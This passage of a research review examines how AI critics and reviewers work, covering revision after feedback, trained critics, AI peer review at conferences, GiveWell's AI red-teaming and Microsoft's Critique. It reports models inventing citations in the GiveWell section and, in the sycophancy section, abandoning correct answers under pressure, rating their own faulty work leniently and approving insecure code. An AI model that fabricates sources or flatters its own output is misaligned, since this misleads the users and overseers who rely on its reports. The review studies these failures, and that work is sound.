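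It remains unclear why models resist feedback. Their resistance did not depend on their confidence, how familiar the topic was or how many steps the problem needed, and different models got stuck on different questions. Making a model generate 25 answers and discard those it had already tried raised accuracy, but not to the target. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also made limited use of a teacher's feedback over several turns.

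Even a failed test, which is about the strongest evidence of an error, often doesn't lead to a repair. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents that carry out tasks through a computer's command line and check their own work. When a check signalled an error, it was right 93% of the time. On average, the agents detected 61% of their errors and repaired 49% of the errors they correctly detected, so they fixed roughly 30% of their errors.

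How a critique reaches the generator can matter more than how often such critiques are right. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, 2026) compared two systems for solving mathematics problems. In one, a reviewer put its advice in a separate field, which the model writing the solution could ignore. In the other, several models discussed a shared solution and had to approve it together. The separate reviewer's warnings were right more often (86% against 64%), but that system solved fewer problems because its valid critiques less often changed the answer.

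A critique also has to include the information the generator needs to correct the error. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* points out that if a critic flags a wrong value without supplying the right one, the generator can only guess again. For an obscure fact that the model never learned, the guess will almost always be wrong, so the critic can detect more errors without making the work more accurate. The same is true of many premises. If a critic questions the clinic's 80%, for example, the generator has no better figure to use unless the critic also supplies the one from the appointment log.

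Criticism without supporting evidence can also do harm. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports tests in which researchers told a chemistry model that its answers were wrong, whether or not they were. The model abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones.

### Fixing one part of a report and breaking another

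Revising a long report to address one criticism can damage other parts of it. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which five research agents revised their reports after simulated user comments. The agents made over 90% of the requested changes. But when a comment asked for new or corrected content, the revision also removed or weakened an average of 31% of the required points that the earlier draft had covered. When comments were only about formatting, the figure was 21%. Citations usually got worse too.

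One likely reason is that the agents rewrite the whole report each time. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three models over three drafts. Between the second and third drafts, GPT-4.1 kept 27% of the web pages it had cited and no longer met 24% of the grading criteria it had already met. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 54% and 9%.

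The first round of criticism still raised scores by 8 to 15 points, while telling an agent to reflect on its own report changed them by −0.5 to +2.4 points. The effect of the second round ranged from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 5. An AI model wrote the comments using each report's results on the grading criteria, so a critic without those criteria would probably help less.

In one of their cases, a valid objection made a report worse. The report analysed the cash flow of CME Group, which runs financial exchanges, using annual figures from third-party websites. The feedback rightly called for the company's quarterly filings. The agent found some of the figures but not the operating cash flow for one quarter, so every calculation that needed it failed. It also replaced a correct net income figure with a wrong one and dropped a $500 million debt from its list of debts. The report's score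 fell from 14.0 to 10.1 out of 100.

Chen, Li and colleagues tried giving the revision to a separate model better suited to making limited edits. For OpenAI's research agent, this cut the share of points lost or weakened from 30% to 11%. However, the share of cited claims supported by their sources fell by 30 percentage points, compared with 22 when the agent revised the report itself. Checking a revised analysis therefore means rereading the parts that nobody criticised, including the citations.

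### Training models to respond to criticism

A model that changes more of its answers after criticism will usually make more repairs and do more damage. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, tried to increase the repairs without increasing the damage. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards responses that earn a higher reward. The model answers a science question and receives a message that disputes the answer, asks for a check or endorses it. It then answers again, and the reward depends on both answers:

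| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

These numbers discourage the model from changing its answer. Let *p* be the probability that the first answer is right and *q* the probability that an alternative is right. The expected reward is 0.6*p* − 0.1(1 − *p*) for keeping the first answer and *q* − *p* − 0.1(1 − *p* − *q*) for switching. Switching earns more only if *q* is greater than about 1.45*p*. A reward based only on the final answer would favour switching whenever *q* is greater than *p*.

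Xu and colleagues trained two small Qwen models and tested them on chemistry, biology and earth science. Average accuracy after criticism rose from 38.2% to 51.5% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 45.4% to 55.6% for the 9-billion-parameter model. Rewarding only the final answer had almost no effect on the larger model.

The reward accounts for only part of the improvement. The full system also includes another model that reads the candidate answers and chooses the final one. Without it, the larger model reached 53.0%. Training had raised repairs from 2.8% to 8.1% of questions and cut damage, meaning right answers lost, from 2.7% to 1.7%. Adding the extra model raised repairs to 13.5% but damage to 4.6%, so the complete system does better overall but loses more right answers than the untrained model.

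The critical messages were templates and contained no evidence. The training may teach a model to recheck its reasoning, but the experiment doesn't test whether the model can distinguish a well-supported objection from a weak one.

Another approach is to train the critic. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, first compared untrained critics of different sizes. The larger ones wrote critiques that a judge rated more highly, but these did not reliably produce better revisions. They then trained a critic with 8 billion parameters on how well its advice worked. For each draft, it wrote four critiques, and a second model revised the draft once for each. An AI judge considered four questions:

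1. Does the critique identify a real and important weakness?
2. Did the second model follow the advice?
3. Did that aspect of the draft improve?
4. Do the critique and revision still fit the original instructions?

The judge then gave each critique a reward *r* from 1 to 10. Training favours the critiques with above-average rewards within each group of four, as measured by (*r* − mean) / standard deviation.

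Kim and colleagues measured the effect of the advice by having the same model revise the same drafts with different kinds of feedback. The drafts averaged 72.33 on a test of writing quality.

| Feedback on the draft | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| None, only an instruction to revise | 0.97 |
| Generic advice | 1.01 |
| The trained critic's comments on a different draft | 0.55 |
| Untrained critic with 120 billion parameters | 1.49 |
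| Critic trained only on the quality of its critiques | 1.90 |
| Critic trained only on the quality of the revisions | 2.11 |
| Critic trained on whether its advice worked | 2.78 |

The best critic's advice helped only with the draft it was written about, but about a third of the gain also appeared when the model revised without any critique. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found a similar effect with problems that users had reported in a model's answers. A large model fixed 89% of them after reading the user's feedback and 70% without it. Experiments that don't test revision without critique, including Tanveer's, may overstate the critic's effect by including improvements that a second attempt would have brought anyway.

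When Kim and colleagues used the best critic's advice to train the drafting model, its score rose to 75.96 with no critic present. Further training that alternated between the two models raised it to 76.72. The tests covered creative writing and research reports, and did not measure whether the critic found false premises. The reward might even discourage objections to a central premise, because acting on one may require new research and a different conclusion, which is harder than adding an example. The judge considers importance, but a serious objection that the reviser can't act on will still tend to get a low score.

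### Five autonomous research projects

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes complete studies by AI agents, using models close to the best of December 2026. In each of five runs, an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol proposed 15 to 17 research questions about social or environmental problems, and a second model, GPT-6 Astra, criticised the agent's top five. The agent then decided which criticisms to accept, chose a question, carried out the study and wrote a paper.

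The critic raised 21 to 26 points per run, and the agents adopted 89 of the 119 points at least in part. The critique did not change the agent's choice of question in any run. This is partly because the agent was instructed not to accept or reject a question based on the critic's rankings or suggested topics. The agent could still have chosen differently by lowering a question's score in response to other criticism.

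In every run, the critique changed how the agents measured things. One agent planned to estimate changes in the diversity of Swiss crops, using the same map to calibrate and test its estimates, so any error in the map would have affected both steps. After the critique, it switched to farmers' declarations of what they grew, but this did not fully solve the problem. A later reviewer found that the agent had used the same declarations both as the truth and as the data for checking it.

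That reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, reran each study and made 40 criticisms across the five papers. The agents adopted 29 in full and 11 in part. The most serious concerned a study of whether numerical summaries of satellite images help match similar wetlands. The agent had also run the test with shuffled data, which produced changes as large as the real data did, but its draft still presented the improvement as a result. The revised paper states that an improvement due to the satellite data "was not established".

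These adoption rates count the changes made, but nobody checked how many of those changes fixed a problem. Claude did not review the final versions, and Fujimura did not compare the papers' quality before and after criticism. Two other models reviewed the final papers, and in 19 of their 20 reviews they judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. Some of the runs would probably have needed a different question to avoid this.

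## AI critics in use: conferences, a charity evaluator and a research product

Organisations that use AI critics tend to ask people whether the critiques helped, because they have no complete list of the flaws in ordinary work. They usually ask the people whose work was criticised, or the reviewers and staff who had to read the objections. These people know the subject, but they can only credit a critic with flaws they come to recognise, and they may welcome a mistaken objection or dismiss a sound one.

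Most of the available evidence concerns conference papers, economic studies and a charity evaluator's research, all written by people. The exception is a Microsoft product in which one AI model reviews a report by another. An AI critic probably shares fewer blind spots with a human author than with another model, so success in critiquing human work may not carry over to AI-written analyses.

### AI reviews for 22,977 conference papers

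The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before. The organisers gave one AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review, as Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. Each AI review was clearly labelled, contained no score or recommendation, and appeared alongside at least two human reviews. OpenAI's GPT-5, which is well behind the leading models of December 2026, wrote all the AI reviews in less than a day for under $1 per paper.

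GPT-5 examined each paper in five stages:

1. **Story:** the problem, the gap in earlier work that the paper claims to fill, and whether the evidence supports the main claim.
2. **Presentation:** clarity and organisation.
3. **Evaluations:** data, comparisons and statistics.
4. **Correctness:** equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables.
5. **Significance:** how the paper compares with related published work.

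It could run code in the third and fourth stages and search the web in the fifth. It then drafted a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and factual mistakes, and revised it.

The organisers asked authors and committee members to rate both kinds of review on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). They received 5,834 responses, of which 2,009 concerned AI reviews. On average, AI reviews did better on six of the nine criteria that Biswas and colleagues compared. The table shows the five largest advantages and all three disadvantages.

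| Criterion | Difference in favour of AI reviews |
|---|---|
| Identified technical errors accurately | +0.67 |
| Raised points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Made useful suggestions about presentation | +0.54 |
| Made useful suggestions about research design | +0.49 |
| Was thorough | +0.48 |
| Made wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Contained technical errors | −0.22 |
| Overemphasised minor issues | −0.38 |

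Respondents thus thought the AI reviews found more errors but also made more. CriticGPT's longer critiques of code showed the same pattern.

These averages come from different mixes of authors and committee members. Authors gave 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors are harsher raters in general, the combined figures overstate how well AI reviews did against human ones. When Biswas and colleagues compared ratings within each group, the preference for AI reviews was weaker among committee members than among authors. The survey was voluntary and drew only about one response for every eleven AI reviews.

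Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review raised concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it changed their view of the paper. Among authors, 34.4% agreed that it raised important points the human reviews had left out, and 37.6% disagreed.

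The written comments help explain how a review can be useful without changing anyone's mind. Respondents most often praised the AI reviews for turning criticisms into specific suggestions for revision. Their most frequent complaint was poor judgement of a paper's novelty, significance and impact. They also complained of nitpicking, excessive length, factual errors and a shallow grasp of the field. One author wrote that the review sometimes leaned towards "exhaustive checklists" and did not identify which issues mattered most. This is a serious weakness in premise critique, because the reader still has to work out which objections threaten the conclusion.

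Biswas and colleagues also ran a planted-flaw test. GPT-5.4 inserted 783 errors, one at a time, into 120 papers from the previous year's conference. GPT-5 then reviewed each altered paper twice, once with a single prompt and once with the full system.

| Kind of error | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35.3% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 41.6% | 56.7% |
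| Evaluations | 51.6% | 75.5% |
| Correctness | 61.1% | 76.4% |
| Significance | 26.0% | 44.8% |
| All | 42.9% | 63.9% |

Errors in the story are the most like false premises, and the full system's gain over the single prompt was largest for them. The full system also used more computation, which may account for some of the improvement. But each stage was better than the others at catching its own kind of error, so the separate instructions probably helped as well.

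The final review also left out some errors that the system had found. The significance stage caught 53.3% of the significance errors, but the final review mentioned only 44.8%. Some omissions may have been reasonable, because not every planted error was worth mentioning. Two people inspected 35 of the planted errors and agreed that 22 belonged in a peer review and nine were too minor. They agreed on only three of the seven significance errors. The test measured recall but not false alarms, so it can't show whether the full system also raised more mistaken objections as it found more errors.

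### Criticism before submission

A critique is more useful to authors if it arrives while they can still change the paper. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Google offered to authors shortly before the deadlines of two conferences, STOC (theoretical computer science) and ICML (machine learning). The tool reviewed more than 4,700 papers, and only the authors saw the reviews. It ran on a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which is also well behind today's leading models.

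Jayaram and colleagues designed the Paper Assistant Tool so that people wouldn't have to search through many separate AI reviews to find a critical error. If each review raises ten issues and has a 10% chance of catching the error, someone would have to read about 100 issues on average to find it. The tool divides a paper into segments and uses more computation on the difficult ones. Separate agents review the segments, each with the whole paper for context. Another agent then merges their reports, removes duplicates and uses Google search to check for invented papers or theorems.

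The team tested this design with a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 26 papers in mathematics and computer science. All had faulty equations or proofs that their authors had missed and that later led to a correction or retraction. A single call to the model found 16 of the 29 known errors (55.2%), and the full tool found 26 (89.7%). In a paper on Banach spaces, the single call accepted a false claim, while the full tool produced a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem. An AI model graded the results, and a member of the team checked every grade. As in the AAAI test, the published figures cover only recall.

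After the conference trials, Google surveyed the authors:

| | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use the tool again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Found the feedback very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Found the feedback mostly or entirely factual | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Learned of a serious error in their theory | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| Ran new experiments because of the feedback | Not reported | 31% |

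More than 90% of respondents found the feedback helpful, though a large minority did not consider it mostly factual. Authors know their own papers well enough to dismiss many false objections quickly, so one good objection can make up for several bad ones. A manager with an AI-written forecast knows less about how the AI produced it and might find similar feedback much harder to use.

An error counted as serious if it took more than an hour to fix, whether or not it threatened the paper's conclusion. One STOC author, Jason Li, described an error that was easy to fix but took two hours to write up. Another author reported an "embarrassingly simple bug" that had gone unnoticed for months, and fixing it required changing or adding seven or eight pages.

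People who had benefited from the tool may have been more likely to respond. The percentages correspond to about 14 responses at STOC and 259 at ICML. If each response concerned a different paper, and no other paper had a serious error, the tool would still have found serious errors in more than 250 papers. That is nearly 6% of the papers it reviewed, far below one in three.

Jayaram and colleagues suggest that ICML authors reported more errors because machine-learning papers are less rigorous about theory. But ICML authors also used a later version of the tool that could review a wider range of papers. The survey can't separate these explanations.

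The 31% who ran new experiments are good evidence of uptake, since few authors would do that much work just to be polite. Jayaram and colleagues do not report how often the experiments changed a paper's conclusions, and they had no comparison group of authors who received other feedback, such as a colleague's comments.

The most common complaints were mistakes about dates and recent developments, misread PDFs, and false claims that a proof was wrong. Google reports that better search and file handling have fixed the first two. Wrongly rejected proofs remain a problem, and they take an author the most work to check.

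### When authors preferred the cheaper critic

The AAAI system and Google's tool both found more known errors than a single call to a model. But more elaborate criticism is not always more useful to authors. *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?* (Havranek and Irsova, 2026) tested this with researchers who had written 44 meta-analyses in economics, studies that combine the results of earlier studies. Each researcher received three AI reports on their own paper and ranked them by how useful they would be for improving it.

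One report came from a single pass by a leading model. The other two came from tools called mad-research and paper-workshop, in which several AI agents debate the paper. Havranek and Irsova had built both tools and expected them to do better than the single pass. They registered their plan in advance, hid the source of each report, and held all three to the same length and template.

The authors preferred the single pass, ranking it an average of 0.66 places above mad-research (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.00) and 0.57 places above paper-workshop (0.16 to 0.95). These gaps imply average positions of about 1.6 for the single pass, 2.2 for paper-workshop and 2.3 for mad-research. Paper-workshop used roughly thirty times as many tokens as the single pass.

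This doesn't contradict the other results, because finding a known error is a different task from writing a useful report, and dividing a paper among specialised reviewers differs from having agents debate it. The fixed length may also have hurt the debate tools by limiting how many problems they could list. The experiment covered only finished papers in one field, but it does show that extra computation can fail to produce anything the author values.

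Havranek and Irsova also compared the authors' opinions with those of three AI judges. Authors who remembered their journal's referee report, written by a human expert, usually ranked it first and never last. In a separate exercise, the AI judges almost always ranked the referee report last. Authors may have thought more highly of a report that had already helped them publish, but that would hardly explain such a large reversal.

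The choice of judge could also have changed the experiment's main result. Gemini would have ranked paper-workshop first among the three AI reports, so if Havranek and Irsova had used Gemini in place of the authors, they would have concluded that their more expensive tool was worth the money. A bias toward text from its own model family can't explain Gemini's ranking, because no Gemini model had written any of the reports.

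Authors are imperfect judges too, since they may underrate an objection that would force them to redo a study. The experiment also measured perceived usefulness rather than validity. But authors know which problems they have already considered and which suggestions are practical, while an AI judge that sees only the paper and the reports has to guess.

### GiveWell's red teaming of its own research

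GiveWell researches charitable programmes and directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year to the ones it finds most cost-effective. Its staff sometimes "red team" their research, which means looking for ways it could be wrong. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes an attempt to have AI do this for six health programmes. GiveWell's staff wrote the analyses that the AI criticised, and GiveWell's researchers judged the critiques.

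For each programme, the procedure was as follows:

1. ChatGPT 5 Pro searches the academic literature and writes a summary of 15 to 20 pages.
2. Staff give a model this summary, GiveWell's published report and some internal documents.
3. The model lists 20 to 30 possible objections, checks whether the report already covers each one, estimates its effect on cost-effectiveness, and selects the best 15.
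4. Researchers who know the programme decide which objections deserve investigation.

For each report, staff spent about 15 minutes preparing the material and an hour reviewing the output. Between May and September 2025 they tried Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5 Pro, all much weaker than the leading models of December 2026. They found ChatGPT's critiques the most consistently useful.

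About 85% of the objections were unlikely to affect GiveWell's conclusions or rested on misunderstandings. The table shows how many survived for each programme.

| Programme | Objections | Worth investigating | Of these, new to GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water chlorination | About 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Treatment of acute malnutrition | About 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Syphilis screening and treatment | About 15 | 3 | 2 |
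| Malaria vaccines | About 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Insecticide-treated bed nets | About 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | Three separate lists | 3 | 0 |

Excluding the last row, 14 of about 85 objections were worth investigating, and six of those (7% of the total) were also new. The other eight were concerns that GiveWell's staff already had but that did not appear in the documents they gave the model. Rediscovering them had little practical use, but it shows that the model could identify problems experts considered real. On seasonal malaria medicine, the model raised some of the same monitoring concerns as a human team that had worked on the question for several weeks.

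One of the new objections concerned GiveWell's estimate of the benefits of malnutrition treatment, which was based partly on comparing children's weights on admission and discharge. A child's measured weight varies with hydration, the time of day and weighing errors, and programmes admit children when their measurements are especially low. Some would therefore weigh more at the second measurement even without treatment, an effect called regression to the mean. GiveWell agreed that this probably inflates its estimate, although its model also leaves out some benefits of treatment, such as antibiotics.

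Another objection was that better housing might explain some of the fall in malaria that GiveWell attributes to bed nets. Of the 23 studies in the main review behind its estimate, 18 took place before 2000. Staff were unsure how housing affects the value of a net, but they already suspected that conditions had changed since the trials, and they decided to re-examine their adjustment for that change. The clinic's 80% attendance figure had a similar problem, since it was accurate only for an earlier period.

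The model's third objection was that flooding leaves more suspended solids in water, which makes chlorine less effective, and that none of the trials measuring deaths had taken place in a year of severe floods. GiveWell confirmed the general effect with published studies but had not checked the claim about the trials.

### A reasonable concern with invented evidence

The model also warned that free chlorine dispensers might reduce officials' incentive to invest in piped water, citing 2024 focus groups in Kenya and Malawi. When staff asked for details, it could not support the claim, and staff searched but found no such focus groups. In the syphilis critique, the model cited World Health Organization alerts about supplies of a penicillin drug, and GiveWell believes it invented those alerts too.

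GiveWell still considered the concern about piped water plausible and planned to discuss it with local officials and experts. The objection's citation was false, so staff could not use it as evidence, but rejecting the whole objection for that reason would have meant losing a question worth investigating.

AI critics don't always invent sources this often. Biswas and colleagues checked 1,356 citations in a sample of 100 AAAI reviews and found one mistake, a real paper credited to the wrong venue.

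The models also suggested effects on cost-effectiveness, such as a 15–25% reduction, without a sound basis, perhaps because they could not work with GiveWell's complex spreadsheets. They criticised data that GiveWell does not use. In a post inviting outside comments, GiveWell added that AI did not help filter the objections it had generated, so researchers had to do all the filtering.

One commenter noted that the objection about flooding came without sources, which made it slow to check. GiveWell replied that asking for many citations at the start had produced worse critiques, so staff asked for sources only when an objection looked credible. This saves time, but the model then looks for support after making the claim.

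The same commenter asked whether researchers would have found more by spending the time on the literature. GiveWell had not made that comparison rigorously. Across the six programmes, staff spent at least 75 minutes per new issue, not counting the time to investigate it. GiveWell's impression was that the effort was worthwhile for less-studied subjects such as syphilis treatment but not for bed nets, where staff had already found most of the problems. When fewer flaws remain, a larger share of objections will be wrong or redundant.

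When GiveWell published its findings in January 2026, its staff had the impression that newer models had raised the share of relevant objections to about 30%, but they had not repeated the test systematically.

### Was the workflow at fault?

In *GiveWell’s AI red-teaming limitations aren’t a model problem* (2026), Todd, an outside author, argued that GiveWell had used the models badly by making a single model read everything, think of objections and find evidence for them all at once. Todd built an alternative and tried it on water chlorination.

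In this system, one agent divides the subject into narrow questions. Other agents investigate them, each given a description of the data GiveWell uses and the adjustments it already makes. A verifier then checks every citation and factual claim, and another agent runs the proposed changes through GiveWell's spreadsheet. Two more agents argue over each objection, and a final one writes the report. Computing costs were about $30.

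Of 31 objections, 30 passed the verifier and 28 survived the argument. Todd reported this as a success rate of about 90%, compared with 15% to 30% for GiveWell. The two rates measure different things, because GiveWell's researchers judged which objections were useful, while Todd's own agents judged which ones survived. Todd acknowledged that the filters might be too lenient.

Readers raised two further objections. One was that GiveWell's published analysis might have leaked into the results. Todd answered that the verifier had not consulted GiveWell's material and that the system had found issues GiveWell missed. That only partly answers the objection, because the system used GiveWell's published AI critiques as an input. One of its four "critical" findings, that the parasite *Cryptosporidium* resists chlorine, was already in GiveWell's AI output, though without a verified citation.

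The other objection was that the improvement might come from the model, since GiveWell's baseline came from GPT and Todd's system used Claude. Todd replied that any decent model would have given the same result, but the post does not describe running the same system with GPT.

Todd may still be right that the workflow matters. A GiveWell employee replied that the organisation had since built its own multi-agent system, which performed better than its original method. Most of its agents take on different critical "personas", and a few check quality. GiveWell had expected only marginal gains from such complexity. But the reply contained no figures, and Havranek and Irsova's debate tools show that builders can overestimate the value of a more complicated system. A fair test would have GiveWell's researchers rate objections from both systems without knowing which had produced them.

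### Microsoft's Critique

Microsoft sells a research agent called Researcher as part of its Copilot assistant. In March 2026 it added a feature called Critique, in which one AI model, GPT, plans the research, finds sources and drafts a report, and another, Claude, reviews the draft and writes an improved version. The feature therefore does not depend on GPT revising its own draft in response to the criticism.

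*Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), Microsoft's announcement, describes three parts of the reviewer's rubric: reputable sources that suit the subject, a full answer to the request, and a reliable source and precise citation for every key claim. These checks should catch many unsupported statements, but they could miss a problem with a premise like the clinic's 80%, which has a reputable source and an exact citation. The completeness requirement might lead Claude to check what has changed since September, but the rubric as described doesn't require it to look for evidence against a well-sourced claim.

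Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks in ten fields. Researchers from academia and the AI search company Perplexity derived the tasks from real requests. Graders score each report against task-specific requirements for factual accuracy, breadth and depth, presentation and citations. Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher than Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6, the best system in the original DRACO paper. Microsoft reports this as a 13.88% relative improvement, which implies scores of about 57 and 50.

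That comparison is weak evidence about the effect of criticism, because the two products differ in much more than whether they have a reviewer. It also leaves out OpenAI's newer Deep Research system, as The Decoder's *Microsoft rolls out Copilot Cowork more broadly* pointed out.

A separate comparison with Microsoft's own single-model Researcher is more informative. Critique raised scores by 3.33 points for breadth and depth, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy. Citation quality also improved, mainly through better use of sources the report already had. The gains were statistically significant on all four measures and in eight of the ten fields. The exceptions were academic questions and "needle in a haystack" tasks, which require finding an obscure fact.

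Even here, Critique adds both a second model and a second pass over the report. Microsoft did not report what happens when GPT reviews its own draft or when a model revises without a critique. Revision without a critique accounted for about a third of the improvement in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Microsoft also did not count how often Claude removed or altered correct statements. The accuracy score could rise even if some reports lost true and important statements.

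Microsoft ran the test itself and used an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, as the judge. gauravanand's announcement describes it as the strictest of the three judges in the DRACO paper. GPT-5.2 is from the same family as the model that drafts Critique's reports, while Perplexity's system used Claude. If GPT-5.2 scores its own family's work more highly, that would help Critique in the 7-point comparison, although Claude edits Critique's final text. DRACO's specific requirements leave a judge less freedom than Havranek and Irsova's question about usefulness, so GPT-5.2 may be more reliable here than the AI judges were there. But the test did not include users' views on whether the revised reports helped them.

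At launch, Critique ran by default. It now runs only when the user selects it, according to Microsoft's *Auto Critique and Model Council features in Researcher (Frontier program)* (2026), a notice to administrators revised on 29 April. Microsoft's help page *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* still describes it as the default. In August, Microsoft (2026) moved the planned general release from July to December and still listed Critique as "in development". According to a separate help page, Microsoft offers it only through Frontier, an early-access programme.

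The March announcement also introduced Council, which gives the same question to a GPT model and a Claude model. Each writes a complete report, and a third model summarises where the two agree, where they differ and what each adds. Seeing both reports could help a reader notice a disputed assumption that a single edited report would not show. However, the two models may agree only because they used the same source or made the same mistake. Microsoft's announcement included no test results for Council.

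## Tests of sycophantic critique

An AI critic often receives social cues along with an analysis and the evidence about it. The clinic's manager might mention having written the forecast, or answer an objection with "Are you sure?" Neither remark contains evidence about attendance, so neither should change the critique. To test for sycophancy, researchers change only the social cue, keep the work and the evidence the same, and compare the model's responses. With enough pairs of responses to average out chance variation, any remaining difference comes from the cue.

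Critiques are hard to score, so most of these tests use questions with known answers and count how often a model abandons a correct answer. This is a reasonable proxy for how often a critic drops a correct objection, but a poorer one for how often it keeps the objection and obscures it with praise.

### Softer feedback and ordinary courtesy

Sharma and colleagues established the test for softened feedback in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They asked chatbots to comment on the same text with and without a remark from the user about it. The feedback was more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it. The models they tested are far behind those of December 2026, but researchers still compare pairs of responses and record which is more positive.

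A critique can be more positive without being weaker. Psychologists use the term "conversational receptiveness" for language that shows a willingness to engage with another person's view, even while disagreeing with it. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) tested whether measures of sycophancy can distinguish sycophancy from receptiveness. They had GPT-5.6 Terra write more receptive versions of Reddit comments that told people they had behaved badly. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewrites scored as much more sycophantic on a combination of four measures: positivity, validation, indirectness and acceptance of the person's framing.

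Courtesy also has practical value. In an experiment by Isley and colleagues, 200 participants rated the receptive versions of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale, and thought the person being criticised would be more likely to listen. For AI-written comments, the gain in rating was only 0.13 points.

A test of softened critique should therefore check which objections remain and how serious the critic considers them. For example, a critic could tell the clinic's manager, "The annual figure was a sensible starting point, but attendance has been 90% since September, and at that rate you will be 70 visits a month short." Or the critic could say, "This is a careful forecast, though you may want to keep an eye on attendance." Both responses are polite, but only the first makes it clear that the forecast's conclusion is in doubt.

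Asking a model to be more receptive can also make it more deferential. Isley and colleagues largely avoided this by first anchoring the model to its independent judgement. They studied moral advice, but a model critiquing forecasts could similarly list its objections before learning who wrote the work, and consider tone afterwards.

### Leniency towards a model's own work

A model may favour its own work when it acts as a critic. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models from 2024 and 2025 rate the correctness or risk of code and other actions. Each model rated the same item both in a new conversation, where the user supplied it, and in one where it appeared as the model's own output.

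When a model rated patches in a new conversation, a patch that passed its tests had a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than one that failed. That figure fell to 92% when the model rated a patch from its previous turn, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in the same response, mainly because it gave faulty patches higher ratings. In another test, where planted comments had led a model to write insecure code, bias toward its own work made the model five times as likely to approve the code.

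The size of the bias depended on how the conversation was structured. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code typically moved the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. The bias was much weaker, and often absent, when another model had written the item in the earlier turn. Allowing the model to reason for longer did not consistently reduce the bias.

These results don't necessarily conflict with Tanveer's experiment, in which Gemini rejected 35% of its own right answers. Gemini reviewed only the last part of each solution, so it was probably reading supplied text rather than its own previous turn, and Khullar and colleagues would expect little leniency in that case. A reviewer can also be lenient towards its own work and still reject far too much of it, for example, if it rejects 45% of right answers in a new conversation and 35% in the original one.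 The two studies also measured different errors, since the leniency mostly affected faulty work and the 35% is the rejection rate for correct work.

Song's comparison of reviewers is harder to reconcile with the other findings, because a fresh session had no significant advantage over the original one. One possible reason is that Song's reviewers had to list errors rather than give a rating, which may make generous reviews less likely.

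### Dropping a correct objection

Whoever wrote an analysis can push back with a counterargument or just express doubt. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested counterarguments on seven models, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They first instructed a model to write an argument for a wrong answer. In a new session, the model answered the question. If it was right, it then read the argument and answered again.

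Models abandoned between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama 3.1 8B) of their correct answers, with GPT-5.1 at 23.4%. The average by subject ranged from 20.9% in elementary mathematics to 80.8% in moral disputes. A model is probably more likely to abandon an objection to a premise about next year's attendance than an objection to a sum, because a plausible case against the first is easier to make.

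Not all of these reversals are sycophantic, since an argument can persuade on its merits. Nikeghbal and colleagues presented arguments with and without a note saying that the model itself had produced them in an earlier session. The note increased reversals in every model, by an average of 7.1 percentage points and by as much as 18.7. Without the note, models still abandoned nearly half of their correct answers on average, so the arguments themselves had a much larger effect.

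The most stable models also tended to write the most persuasive wrong arguments. GPT-5.1 wrote 24.4% of the arguments that changed the most models' answers, more than any other model. A weaker critic could therefore find it hard to resist a capable generator that defends a false premise. But the models ran with reasoning switched off, and the study did not test whether a good argument could correct a wrong answer.

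Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured changes in both directions. Small open models answered multiple-choice questions and then all received the same challenge: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Lee varied the maximum length of the reply they could write before giving a final answer. The table shows the results for the Qwen models on MMLU (the same set of 57 subjects) and ARC (a set of science questions).

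| Model and test | Reply limit (tokens) | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
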